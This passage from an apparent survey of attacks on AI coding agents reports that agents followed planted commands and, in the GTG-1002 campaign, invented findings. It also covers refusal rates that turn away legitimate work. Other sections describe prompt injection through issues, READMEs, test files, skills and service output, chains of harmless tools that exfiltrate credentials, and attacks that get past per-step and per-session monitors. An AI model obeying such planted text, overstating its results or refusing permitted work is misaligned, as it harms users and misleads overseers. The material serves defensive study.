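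Because agents can also delete files by accident, an attack test needs a baseline. On the 150 harmless tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench*, frontier agents completed 95.1% on average, but 58.2% of all runs ended with the task done and the designated harm present. The researchers selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm, so 58.2% isn't the accident rate for ordinary work. But it shows that a tester who only counts damaged files may count accidents as successes for the adversary. The tester can correct for this by running the same task without the planted text and comparing the rates of harm.

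Authorisation works differently for G2 when a user asks for ransomware directly. The harness can identify the user, so the source is legitimate, but the operator or provider does not permit the objective.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort losses by three properties. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, as when the publishing credential is stolen. Integrity fails when someone changes data or code without authority, such as the library's build configuration. Availability fails when the rightful user loses access to something, as when unfinished work is deleted or encrypted. Encryption also changes the files.

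One attack can move through all three. A thief with the publishing credential can release a malicious version of the library, which breaks its integrity, and that version can then lock the files of everyone who installs it. The threat model therefore needs to define which step counts as success. In the broken-build specification, the adversary succeeds at the first loss, when the credential reaches the adversary's machine. This is sensible because a test can check for it and the developer can't control what happens afterwards.

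Some goals don't fit the three properties well. An attacker who makes a script run at every future commit, or gains administrator rights, may not yet have caused any of the final losses. Shah and Kathrotia group such outcomes under "execution control", which replaces availability in their scheme. They classify overwriting a production database under integrity and have no category for an attack that only makes a machine unusable.

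### Harmless tools in a harmful sequence

Shah and Kathrotia study what they call compositional exploits, in which an agent combines individually harmless tools and produces an unauthorised result. In their main example, one tool checks configuration files and writes a report to a temporary file, but has no network access. Another tool sends a summary file to a team's web address, but has no permission to read credential files. If the agent runs the checker on a file that contains credentials and passes the report to the sender, the credentials leave the machine, even though neither tool contains malicious code or exceeds its permissions. Chains like this can also pass data through environment variables or the agent's context.

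The paper sorts such chains into eight hazard classes. The success rates below are for an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash with no defence, on 35 tasks per class.

| Hazard class | How the steps combine | Property | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Credential exfiltration | A configuration checker copies secrets into a report, and a notifier sends it out | Confidentiality | 94.3% |
| H2: Git hook persistence | A setup helper prepares a script, and an installer makes it run at each commit | Execution control | 97.1% |
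| H3: Subshell command injection | A formatter writes text that a test runner then treats as a command | Execution control | 57.1% |
| H4: Database clobbering | A cache cleaner lists paths, and a purging tool overwrites database files there | Integrity | 94.3% |
| H5: CI/CD pipeline poisoning | A template tool prepares a snippet, and a sync tool adds it to the automated build | Integrity | 97.1% |
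| H6: Cryptographic downgrade | A logger records a connection error, and a patching tool turns off certificate checks | Integrity | 100.0% |
| H7: Database privilege escalation | A migration helper drafts a change of permissions, and a database client applies it | Execution control | 94.3% |
| H8: Stealth egress tunnelling | Several steps set up a hidden route, such as a redirected Git mirror, for data to leave | Confidentiality | 5.7% |

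Nearly all the H8 runs stalled before the agent had finished setting up the route, so the low rate is not evidence of caution. The objection from Siu and colleagues about incompetent agents applies here. On a wider set of 354 attacks, success rose from 72.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 79.4% with version 3.7 and 84.5% with version 3.8. The paper calls this a scaling law. Three models from one family are weak support for that claim, but the increase is a reason not to assume the agent will keep failing.

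Five scanners examined the 32 tools one at a time and flagged none of them. This is weak evidence against the scanners, because the tools are harmless on their own and the study's legitimate tasks use the same 32. One of them posts test-coverage figures to a team's chat in a legitimate task and sends out database credentials in an attack, so a scanner that rejected it would have blocked useful software.

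The consequence for judging single commands can be written in a line. Let $h(a_i) = 1$ if action $a_i$ looks harmful when a checker sees it alone, and let $H(\tau) = 1$ if the whole trajectory $\tau$ causes harm. Then it is possible that

$$h(a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{while}\quad H(\tau) = 1.$$

Whether it is safe to send the report depends on what an earlier command wrote into it. This problem can arise without third-party tools, since an agent with a shell can combine ordinary commands for reading, copying and sending files in the same way.

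Looking at the order of commands helps. Qin and colleagues' guard records past actions and checks for patterns such as reading a secret and then contacting the network. But many legitimate tasks follow the same pattern, because one configuration file may hold both a password and a port number. When Shah and Kathrotia treated everything from such a file as secret, their defence raised false alarms on 10% of legitimate developer tasks. Tracking individual values reduced this to 2%.

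The harm can also occur after the session ends. In 30 further tasks, the agent's change to a test or build file was meant to take effect only in a later automated build, and 8 of these attacks succeeded. Shah and Kathrotia ran the later build as part of the test. Inspecting the machine only when the agent stopped would have missed these successes.

### Working code with a planted weakness

An adversary may also want the agent to write code that does what the developer asked but contains a weakness, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The build works again and the tests pass. No harmful command has run, so G1 doesn't apply. G2 doesn't apply either, because the code serves the developer's purpose, unlike ransomware. The damage comes later, when someone exploits the weakness in a program that uses the library. Wu and colleagues include insecure implementations, such as weak cryptography,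 among their execution cases, but those cases start from a harmful request rather than an innocent one like the developer's.

For this goal, success means that the code passes its functional tests, fails a security test, and would have been secure without the adversary's text. The last condition is necessary because agents also write insecure code when no adversary is involved. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 cases in which an agent's code passed functional checks but was insecure. In 52 of them, the agent introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original code.

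Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether a planted instruction file makes this worse. They chose 12 classes of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. For each class, they wrote two files that present removing defensive checks as ordinary engineering guidance, one worded as a recommendation and the other as a forceful demand. They used 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, three for each class, in which an agent fills in a missing region of a real C or C++ project. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with each version of the file.

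A completion counted as secure if it compiled and did not trigger the error detector on an input known to crash the vulnerable code. It counted as functionally plausible if it passed every developer test that the reference fix passed.

The files changed the share of secure completions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The largest change was three tasks, and the study treats anything below six as indistinguishable from chance, because five changed tasks would all go the same way about 6% of the time even if the file had no effect. The study also compared 204 pairs of completions for the same task, one written with a file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one completion was secure, and it was the one written with the file in 15 of them.

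So the experiment gives no good evidence that the files worked, even though the adversary knew which weakness each task involved. It also doesn't show that the files are harmless, because ordinary variation between runs could hide a modest effect when each task is attempted only once, and the security test detects only the weakness that the file targeted.

A threat model should specify whether the adversary also needs the weakness to go unnoticed. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it told the developer that it had left out checks because of instructions in the file, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known. OpenCode's two models rarely mentioned the file outside their reasoning, which a developer may never read. Recognising the attack didn't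 reliably help. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the run without a file, three of these sessions lost security and two gained it.

Insecure code may influence agents more than insecure advice does. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) held the task fixed and varied whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure. All five agents wrote much less secure code when that code was insecure. The tasks and agents differ from those in the instruction-file study, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. An adversary who gets one insecure function merged may still gain more than that one weakness if agents later copy the pattern.

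### Which adversary gains from which harm

A malicious user may want malware for use elsewhere, in which case G2 is enough even if nothing happens on the agent's machine. Harmful execution on the user's own laptop gains them little, since they could run the command themselves. A third party usually wants an effect on the victim's machine or a change in code that other people will run, so malware that sits unused in the victim's repository is of little use to them. The adversary that Fu and colleagues study, for example, can get such effects only through the victim's agent.

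The table below shows what an adversary stands to gain through each channel, which is separate from how often the attack works.

| Channel and adversary | Harmful execution (G1) | Harmful generation (G2) | Planted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, from a malicious user | Useful on a shared service, of little use on the user's own machine | The main gain: malware to use elsewhere | Useful if other people will run the code |
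| Issue or comment, from a stranger | Credentials, deleted files or lasting access | Useful only if the malicious code later runs or ships | Useful if the agent's fix goes into a release |
| Source file or test, from a contributor | The same, and a test can do damage when the agent runs it | Little, since the contributor can write the code directly | A weakness that agents may copy into new code |
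| Instruction file, from a contributor | Effects in every session that loads the file | Useful only if the malicious code later runs or ships | Influence over much of the new code, though the one test described above found no consistent effect |
| Skill, from its publisher | Effects on the machine of each user who enables it | Useful only if the malicious code later runs or ships | Similar weaknesses in many projects |
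| Package, from its publisher | Effects on any machine that installs or runs it | Little, since the package can already contain malware | Little, since the package can already contain the weakness |
| Tool output, from whoever runs the service | Effects in an environment the adversary cannot enter directly | Useful only if the malicious code later runs or ships | Useful if false diagnostics lead the agent to a weak fix |

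## What changes when the person giving the task is the adversary?

In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the adversary may be a user who asks the agent for ransomware to use on another company, or a stranger who files an issue that turns the agent against its own user. When the user is the attacker, a defender lacks most of what they rely on against the stranger.

### Who suffers the harm, and whom should the agent obey?

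When a stranger uses an issue to steal the publishing credential, the developer is the victim, and only the developer's request has authority. The agent only has to notice that sending a credential to an unknown machine does nothing to repair a build, so it doesn't need to work out what the stranger intends.

A malicious user harms people outside the session, such as a company locked out of its files by ransomware, and nothing in the agent's input comes from those people. The user can authorise changes to their own files but not a break-in to someone else's machine, so the agent has to rely on rules set by the operator or the model's provider. The agent also has poor evidence of the user's intent, because the user writes the request and usually controls the repository. A README that describes a training exercise, or a letter that permits a security test, may be fabricated.

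A malicious user may also control the local safeguards. On a laptop, the user configures the sandbox and answers the approval prompts, so if the harness requires approval for each command, the adversary is the one who grants it. The user may also be the operator. Under A4, the adversary cannot control the system prompt, which is realistic for a stranger or a customer of a hosted service. But someone who installs an agent on their own machine can often edit the prompt or switch to a harness that lacks the policy. A policy in the system prompt therefore restrains a malicious user only where someone else writes the prompt. When the agent runs on the user's own machine, the remaining controls are those the provider runs on its servers, such as the model's training against harmful requests and the monitoring of accounts.

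### Defences that take the user's word

TaskShield, one of the defences that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, breaks the user's goal into constraints and blocks tool calls that look unnecessary or out of line with it. If $u$ is the user's task, the rule is roughly

$$\text{permit}(a_i) \iff a_i \text{ serves } u.$$

Let $g$ be the adversary's goal. When the adversary is a stranger who files an issue, $g$ differs from the user's goal $u$, and the rule blocks any action that serves only $g$. It can still miss an action that serves both, such as a build fix that also weakens the library. When the user is the adversary, $g = u$, so the rule allows every step towards the harm. Even a perfect checker of this kind would allow work on the ransomware and block only actions that don't serve it.

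Marking the source of text has the same limit. Spotlighting, another of the comparison defences, marks external content so that the model can tell data from instructions. This gives the model a reason to disregard commands in an issue. But a malicious user's request arrives in the user's own message, where instructions belong, so even accurate marking does not help.

The results on direct malicious requests mostly fit this reasoning. Averaged over six models, harmful execution succeeded in 66.2% of cases with no defence, 64.2% with Spotlighting and 51.1% with TaskShield. The 15-point drop under TaskShield needs explaining, because it had no honest task to compare with. Refusals also rose, from about 12% to 28.3%. Perhaps TaskShield's check rejects some requests because they are openly harmful, and blocking a step as "unnecessary" can break an attack as it can any other program. Spotlighting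 had inconsistent effects on requests for malware, which makes them hard to regard as protection. GPT-oss-120B's refusals fell from 47.5% to 2.5%, while Nemotron-Nano-9B's rose from 0% to 46.2%.

A defence against a malicious user needs a standard that the user did not write. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta, checks each request against fourteen hazard categories, and in the same experiments it cut successful execution to 42.7%.

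| Defence | What it compares | Against a stranger's issue | Against a malicious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Where each piece of text came from | Gives the model a reason to ignore planted instructions | No help, since the user is the real source |
| TaskShield | Each tool call with the user's task | Can block actions that the task doesn't need | No honest task to compare with |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text with fixed hazard categories | Works only if the operator also runs it on project content and tool output | Can still recognise a harmful request |
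| SKILLSHIELD | The agent's situation with a written security policy | The policy stays in force, but nobody has tested it separately on planted instructions | Can still recognise a harmful request, if the user can't edit the prompt |

### The same security test from two people

A fixed standard works best when a request is harmful whoever makes it, but the harm in much security work depends on who is asking. Suppose the library's maintainer rents a server for its downloads and asks a coding agent to scan it for weaknesses and confirm that any it finds are real. This is a penetration test, an attack that the owner of a system permits in order to find its flaws. If someone else sent the same request, word for word, the agent would run the same commands and get the same replies, but the task would be an intrusion. The difference is that the maintainer has a rental contract for the server, which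 the agent has never seen.

The obvious remedy is to ask whether the user has permission. Let $c$ be the event that the user claims to have it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{authorised} \mid c)}{P(\text{unauthorised} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{authorised})}{P(c \mid \text{unauthorised})} \times \frac{P(\text{authorised})}{P(\text{unauthorised})}.$$

The claim is informative only if honest testers make it at a different rate from intruders. Anyone can type it, so the first fraction on the right is probably close to 1. It may be below 1 if honest testers often don't think to mention permission and intruders always do. Evidence that is hard to fake would be more informative. For example, a provider could ask the user to publish a code that the provider chooses on the server, although a contractor who tests a client's systems might not be able to do that.

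One of Wu and colleagues' two methods builds a policy from recorded cases in which an undefended agent complied with a harmful request. A rule produced this way may classify a claim of administrator authorisation as social engineering, meaning manipulation by a false story. The rule is sensible because the claim is so easy to make, but it also applies to administrators who are telling the truth. Policies built this way had the highest benign refusal rates in the study. Under one of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3% of 731 legitimate software tasks, compared with 0.27% under a policy built directly from attack texts. Most of the policies tested led to refusal rates of 0.68% or less. But these were ordinary engineering tasks rather than security tests, so even the low rates don't show how many penetration testers a policy would turn away.

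Refusing both requests for the scan has a price. The maintainer's server stays untested, and its weaknesses remain for someone else to find. If $p$ is the probability that a requester lacks permission, $H$ the expected harm of helping an intruder and $B$ the benefit of helping an honest tester, then refusing everyone is better than helping everyone when

$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

If one requester in fifty is an intruder, refusing a request is better than helping only when the harm from helping an intruder is more than 49 times the benefit of helping a legitimate requester. That may be true of a request to build a working attack on widely used software, but it probably isn't true of a request to check a server's settings. An operator can rarely measure the share of intruders, the harm or the benefit, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about which requests to refuse.

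### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used ordinary requests to get a coding agent, Claude Code, to work for them, largely by claiming to be authorised. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group sought intelligence from roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

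The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was taking part in defensive testing. Their software gave Claude small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and hid the larger plan from it. In the compositional exploits that Shah and Kathrotia studied, harmless steps combined to cause harm within one trajectory. In this campaign, a whole session could look like routine testing, so a monitor that read each session separately might still have missed the attack. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

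Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's description of the attack as "largely executed without human intervention" fits that work better than it fits the decisions. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, which included the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator made the decision to attack during those minutes.

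The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, so an agent that only refused to write a scanner would have hindered it little. Claude gave the group speed and labor, with thousands of requests at peak activity, several per second. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

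Outsiders have little to check Anthropic's account against. The company doesn't name victims, set out its evidence for the attribution, or publish technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. It bases the 80 to 90% figure on request volumes, pace and patterns of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. Anthropic also sells the model and argues in the same document that defenders need models with these abilities, so it has some interest in presenting Claude as capable. But it admits that the false story worked for long enough to launch the campaign and that Claude made things up, both of which make the product look worse. The false claim of authorisation matters most for a threat model, and it doesn't depend on the percentages.

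The problem extends beyond this group. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, lists 37 group designations under *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The listing doesn't show how many of those groups used a coding agent.

### How often do models refuse malicious coding requests?

A developer can make a model refuse more malicious requests by making it refuse more of everything, so a refusal rate means little without a matching figure for legitimate work. *Claude Code*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (the developer's report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports both. The tests used malicious, dual-use and benign tasks in a Claude Code harness.

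| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on dual-use and benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |

Mythos Preview failed to refuse about 3% of the malicious requests, compared with 19% for Sonnet 4.6, but it fell short on about 7% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 2.5% for Sonnet 4.6. If one request in a thousand is malicious and refusals explain the whole difference on legitimate tasks, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Mythos Preview would block about 300 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stopped. The real number is probably lower, because the test includes dual-use cases and most coding work is clearly legitimate. The comparison is also inexact because Sonnet 4.6 ran with what the notes call a "FileTool reminder" and Mythos Preview ran without it.

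Sonnet 5, a later model, shows the same tension. Anthropic reports that on cyber-related cases in Claude Code, it refuses malicious requests "much more reliably" than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses legitimate ones more often.

Scores also depend on the set-up. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, a news article about the older Claude Opus 4.5, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious requests in one agentic coding test. It did worse in Claude Code, on a test that included requests for malware and for code to knock services offline. The two tests used different requests, so the harness may not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating the harness's effect by giving undefended models the same malware requests in three harnesses. Seed 1.6 Flash refused 36.2% of them in mini-SWE-agent, 27.5% in OpenCode and 3.8% in Pi. DeepSeek V3.2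 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 13.8%, 28.8% and 37.5% respectively. A refusal rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a malicious user who can choose the harness will look for one in which the model refuses less.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a slightly different measure, the "safe completion rate", which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can score well by doing only the permissible part of a request, but Wu and colleagues' policies forbid such partial compliance. OpenAI drew its agentic cases from difficult conversations in real use, and scored the model's actions as well as its final reply. It tested the model without the product's additional safeguards, and warns that error rates on such hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic.

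OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful agentic requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests across the wider safety tests. If the same holds for coding, the trade-off in Anthropic's figures is avoidable, and better training can reduce both kinds of error. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra is weak evidence about malware, because it gives no refusal rate for malicious coding requests and the harmful agentic requests it mentions are help with planning violence and committing fraud.

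### Checking the account instead of the story

Better judgment about requests cannot settle the case of the two scans, because the requests are identical. Both companies now also make access depend on who is asking. Astra can refuse more dual-use work from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI is limiting the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first, and will later widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain cybersecurity and biology tasks.

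A vetted account is better evidence than a typed claim because it is harder for an intruder to get. But it can't establish that a particular server belongs to the user, and an honest tester may have permission to test one machine but not another. Someone could also steal the account. Vetting the user doesn't protect against malicious instructions in other people's text. If a vetted tester's agent reads an issue written by a stranger, any instructions in it reach a model that may refuse less than the public version.

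## How does text in project files and tool output lead to harmful commands?

An attacker who wants a developer's publishing credential cannot ask the developer's agent for it directly, but they can put the request in an issue and wait for the agent to read it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first full account of such attacks on real applications built on language models in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They called the technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the model through content it reads rather than through the user's message. Day and colleagues extend this account to code repositories.

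### From an issue to a command

In the broken-build example, the stranger's issue describes a build error like the developer's and adds an instruction for whoever is fixing it. Nothing happens until the developer asks the agent to repair the build. The agent then looks for reports of the same error and opens the issue, and the harness adds the issue's text to the history.

The attack then depends on the agent treating the instruction as relevant to the repair. This is a reasonable mistake, since the issue describes the error the agent is trying to fix and honest bug reports often ask the reader to run something. If the agent makes this mistake, the model may propose the stranger's command. The command can harm the laptop only if the harness runs it, and even then the attack can fail if, for example, the credential isn't at the path the command reads.

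The harness often lets such commands through. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. Outside content could carry instructions to the model in all eight, and in five the researchers could run arbitrary commands without any action or approval by the user. Vendors may since have fixed those flaws. But people also get used to approval prompts, and no vendor can patch that. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who have to approve one action after another may start approving them without reading them.

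A harness can also leak secrets even when it checks every step. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on three vendors' own repositories, where agents respond to pull requests automatically. The agent took commands from a pull request's description, the harness approved them because they looked safe, and the workflow posted the output publicly by default. Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets this way. As in the tool chains that Shah and Kathrotia studied, neither approving the commands nor posting the output was wrong by itself. Anthropic patched each hole that Meged reported, but he says he kept finding new ones and learned from each patch where to look next.

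### Success as a product of probabilities

Let $R$ be the event that the agent reads the planted text, $V$ that it treats the text as relevant, $C$ that it proposes the adversary's command, $X$ that the harness executes the command, and $E$ that the intended effect occurs. Once the text is in place,

$$P(E) = P(R)\,P(V \mid R)\,P(C \mid R,V)\,P(X \mid R,V,C)\,P(E \mid R,V,C,X).$$

Each factor is the probability of one step, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

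The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose the agent opens the issue in 60% of repair sessions, treats the instruction as relevant in 50% of those, and then proposes the command 40% of the time. This developer's harness doesn't ask before running commands, so it executes every one. The credential reaches the stranger in 80% of the cases where the command runs. Then

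$$P(E) = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.096.$$

The attack works in about 9.6% of sessions. If ten developers with the same set-up each ran one such session, and the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be $1 - 0.904^{10}$, or about 64%.

Halving any factor halves the result, but some reductions last longer than others. A stranger can give the issue a better title so that the agent is more likely to open it, but better writing won't get the credential past a network rule that blocks connections to unknown machines.

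The formula's factors depend on the text, the task, the model and the harness, so multiplying a reading rate from one study by a compliance rate from another gives a number that describes neither study. The formula also leaves out planted code, which can run even if the agent never reads it.

### Where the text sits in the repository

Day and colleagues measured two parts of this product. *Reachability* is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file that contains the planted text, and *compliance* is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the command. Compliance therefore combines relevance, whether the agent proposes the command, and whether the harness permits it. The attack success rate is reachability multiplied by compliance.

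The researchers used 100 open-source repositories in ten languages and one agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in OpenCode, with permissive settings. They always asked the agent to explain what the codebase does and how it is organised, which makes an agent read widely. The planted text was an instruction to run a script that only printed two markers, so they could confirm it had run.

In the main experiment, the text was at the top of the README. The researchers compared success with each repository's "modularity", a score from 1 to 10 for how many interacting parts the code has.

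| Modularity score | Reachability | Compliance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent read the text almost as often in the more modular repositories but followed it less. Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a low-effort form of protection, which goes further than their evidence. They compared different repositories without restructuring any, so something else about the modular ones may explain the difference. The part of the score that measures how code is divided among files also did not significantly predict success. The best predictor was how much of a program's behaviour depends on configuration files and environment variables.

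The experiments on placement are more informative because the researchers moved the text themselves, in ten of the repositories. The attack succeeded in 38% of sessions when the text was in a source file two directory levels below the root. This fell to 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four, mainly because the agent opened deep files less often. Within a README, compliance with a plain instruction was 8% at the beginning, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. Compliance with a differently formatted version rose from 6% at the beginning to 20% at the end, so no position is safe in general.

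A notice in AGENTS.md that told agents not to run scripts found in the repository reduced the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, but Day and colleagues expect that an adversary who knew about the notice could write text that gets around it. Giving the project folder a name that suggested a prompt-injection test made no significant difference, even though the agent saw the name throughout the session.

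### The developer's own request

When asked for an explanation, an agent mostly reads files, whereas other ordinary requests lead it to execute them. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters with a benchmark called CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"). The adversary can change any file in the repository but does not know what the developer will ask for.

The researchers took 20 real repositories and four tasks: install the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. They worded each task in four styles, used three sets of skills and rules, and planted the malicious code in two ways, for a total of 1,920 runs. The main agent was Codex with GPT-5.4, which could act without approval. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a mock server, and separately recorded whether the agent warned the user.

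| | Install the project | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the planted file | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Attack succeeded, once the agent had read the file | 26.4% | 51.3% |
| Agent raised an alert, once it had read the file | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| Attack succeeded, all runs | 29.6% | 44.7% |

For the last row, the paper's text gives slightly different rates of 24.9% and 45.5%.

When the developer had asked it to run the tests, an agent that had read the file was about twice as likely to fall for the attack and a third as likely to warn anyone. One pair of runs on axios, a popular JavaScript library, suggests why. When the developer asked for help installing the project, the agent read the setup file, noticed a suspicious step and raised an alert before running it. When the developer asked it to get the tests to pass, the agent read a poisoned test file, took it for ordinary test code and ran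 it without comment. Both requests were casual and innocent, but a request to run the tests authorises the agent to execute whatever the test files contain, and the agent seems to check those files less carefully as a result.

Part of the difference between installing and testing could come from the file, because Zhu and colleagues planted the code in a setup file for the first task and a test file for the second. A better comparison is between running the tests and fixing a bug, since the planted code was in a test file for both. The overall success rate was 45.5% for running the tests and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Some of that gap probably exists because an agent fixing a bug doesn't run every test, so the request may matter as much for what the agent executes as for how suspicious the agent is.

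The attack could also succeed without the agent reading the planted file, because CIPR plants code and not just instructions. When the agent ran the tests, the success rate was 44.7%. Runs in which the agent read the file and the attack then succeeded account for $0.723 \times 0.513$, or about 37 percentage points of that rate. The remaining 7 or 8 points came from runs in which the agent never read the file.

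How the developer phrased a given task had a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time when the request was very short and indirect, against 24.2% with the standard wording. The statistical evidence is weak ($p = 0.036$, with three styles compared against the standard one), and Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. They suggest in one place that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned files, and in another that it makes the agent do less. Their example supports the second explanation. With the short request, the agent made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and never reached the poisoned tests. With the standard wording, it made 52 calls, ran six test commands and triggered the attack. A developer who asks for thorough checking may therefore be more exposed to the attack than one who doesn't.

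Adding security rules increased alerts but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the code had run. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in smaller experiments on Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code was consistently the most resistant.

### Instructions in a skill file

An agent has more reason to follow a skill than an issue, because a skill is supposed to tell it how to work. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to rehearse known attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a step to complete before other work.

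The researchers gave Gemini CLI and Qwen Code the same task in every run, building a simple web app. The harness approved every action automatically and stopped each run after 120 seconds. Because the task was fixed and benign, any attempt to run the planted command must have come from the skill file. But with only one task, they couldn't measure how much the request matters, and the CIPR results suggest it matters a lot. The request also told the agents to review files for available skills before starting, which made them more likely to find the planted text than in much ordinary work.

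Over 5,629 completed runs, the success rate was 95.5–96.1% for Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% for Qwen Code, depending on the scoring rule. A run counted as a success if the agent declared that it would run the command, whether or not it did. A separate check found evidence that the command had run in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the sandbox. They may be right, but their rates still cover only the part of the chain that ends with $C$. They describe the rates as a lower bound on the risk from skills, since more elaborate skills might work better. However, the runs don't measure how often the commands would have done damage.

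Even a declared intention can be hard to identify. Three small language models voted on each transcript. For Qwen Code, one found success in 94.8% of runs and another in 22.4%, and their overall agreement was no better than chance. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of disputed runs without seeing the votes, and this led to an estimate of 70.9%. That is close to the majority vote, so the published figure is plausible, but it depends on many transcripts in which the agent never clearly commits itself.

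Qwen Code did not comply with the planted step in 732 runs. In about half of these it never mentioned the step, and in another quarter it mentioned the step but didn't commit to running it. It dismissed the step as irrelevant to the web app in 10.1% and recognised a threat in 13.0%. Across both agents, explicit recognition occurred in only 2% of all runs, so when an attack fails, it is usually not because the agent detected it. An adversary whose command seemed irrelevant to a web app could choose one that better fits the next developer's task.

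### Messages from a live service

An agent has to find text planted in a file, but it receives an error message from a service when it is already looking for a way to fix something. Fu and colleagues tested this with CARI, their attack through a live component. They built the same small to-do-list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, gave the adversary control of the backend service, and asked the agent to diagnose or repair a failing test. They tested five models against ten attacks in all four languages, with 15 trials per combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%).

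A smaller experiment explains more about why. The researchers delivered the same malicious text in a debugging document, in a passive log, or as the service's direct response to the agent's action. The task always told the agent to look at the relevant source, so $P(R)$ was effectively 1. Each rate below comes from 45 trials.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
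| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Passive log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Direct response from the service | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The model, task and wording were the same in all three conditions, so the large differences must come from how the agent interpreted the text in context. A message returned after the agent's own request fails looks like the next step in the repair. However, the text was written as diagnostic advice, which suits an error message better than a document. An adversary who could write only in a document would choose other words and might do better than 2% or 9%.

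Commercial harnesses reduced these rates. On the Python application, 84.7% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini in a simple research harness, compared with 61.3% in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Deleting the agent's own execution history succeeded every time in both products, while changing a file's permissions and adding a login key never did. The researchers then reworded the three attacks that the products had resisted most, without changing their goals, and success rates rose to between 33% and 73%. Some of the products' resistance therefore depended on the wording of the attack, which this adversary can change.

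A live service can also do harm without getting the agent to run a dangerous command. In one attack, the service returned instructions to keep rebuilding and retesting for up to 100 attempts. When the attack succeeded, the agent used about 12 million tokens on average, compared with 6,000 for the normal task. The damage would have been much smaller if the research harness had limited the number of steps.

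### Laboratory figures and the number of attempts

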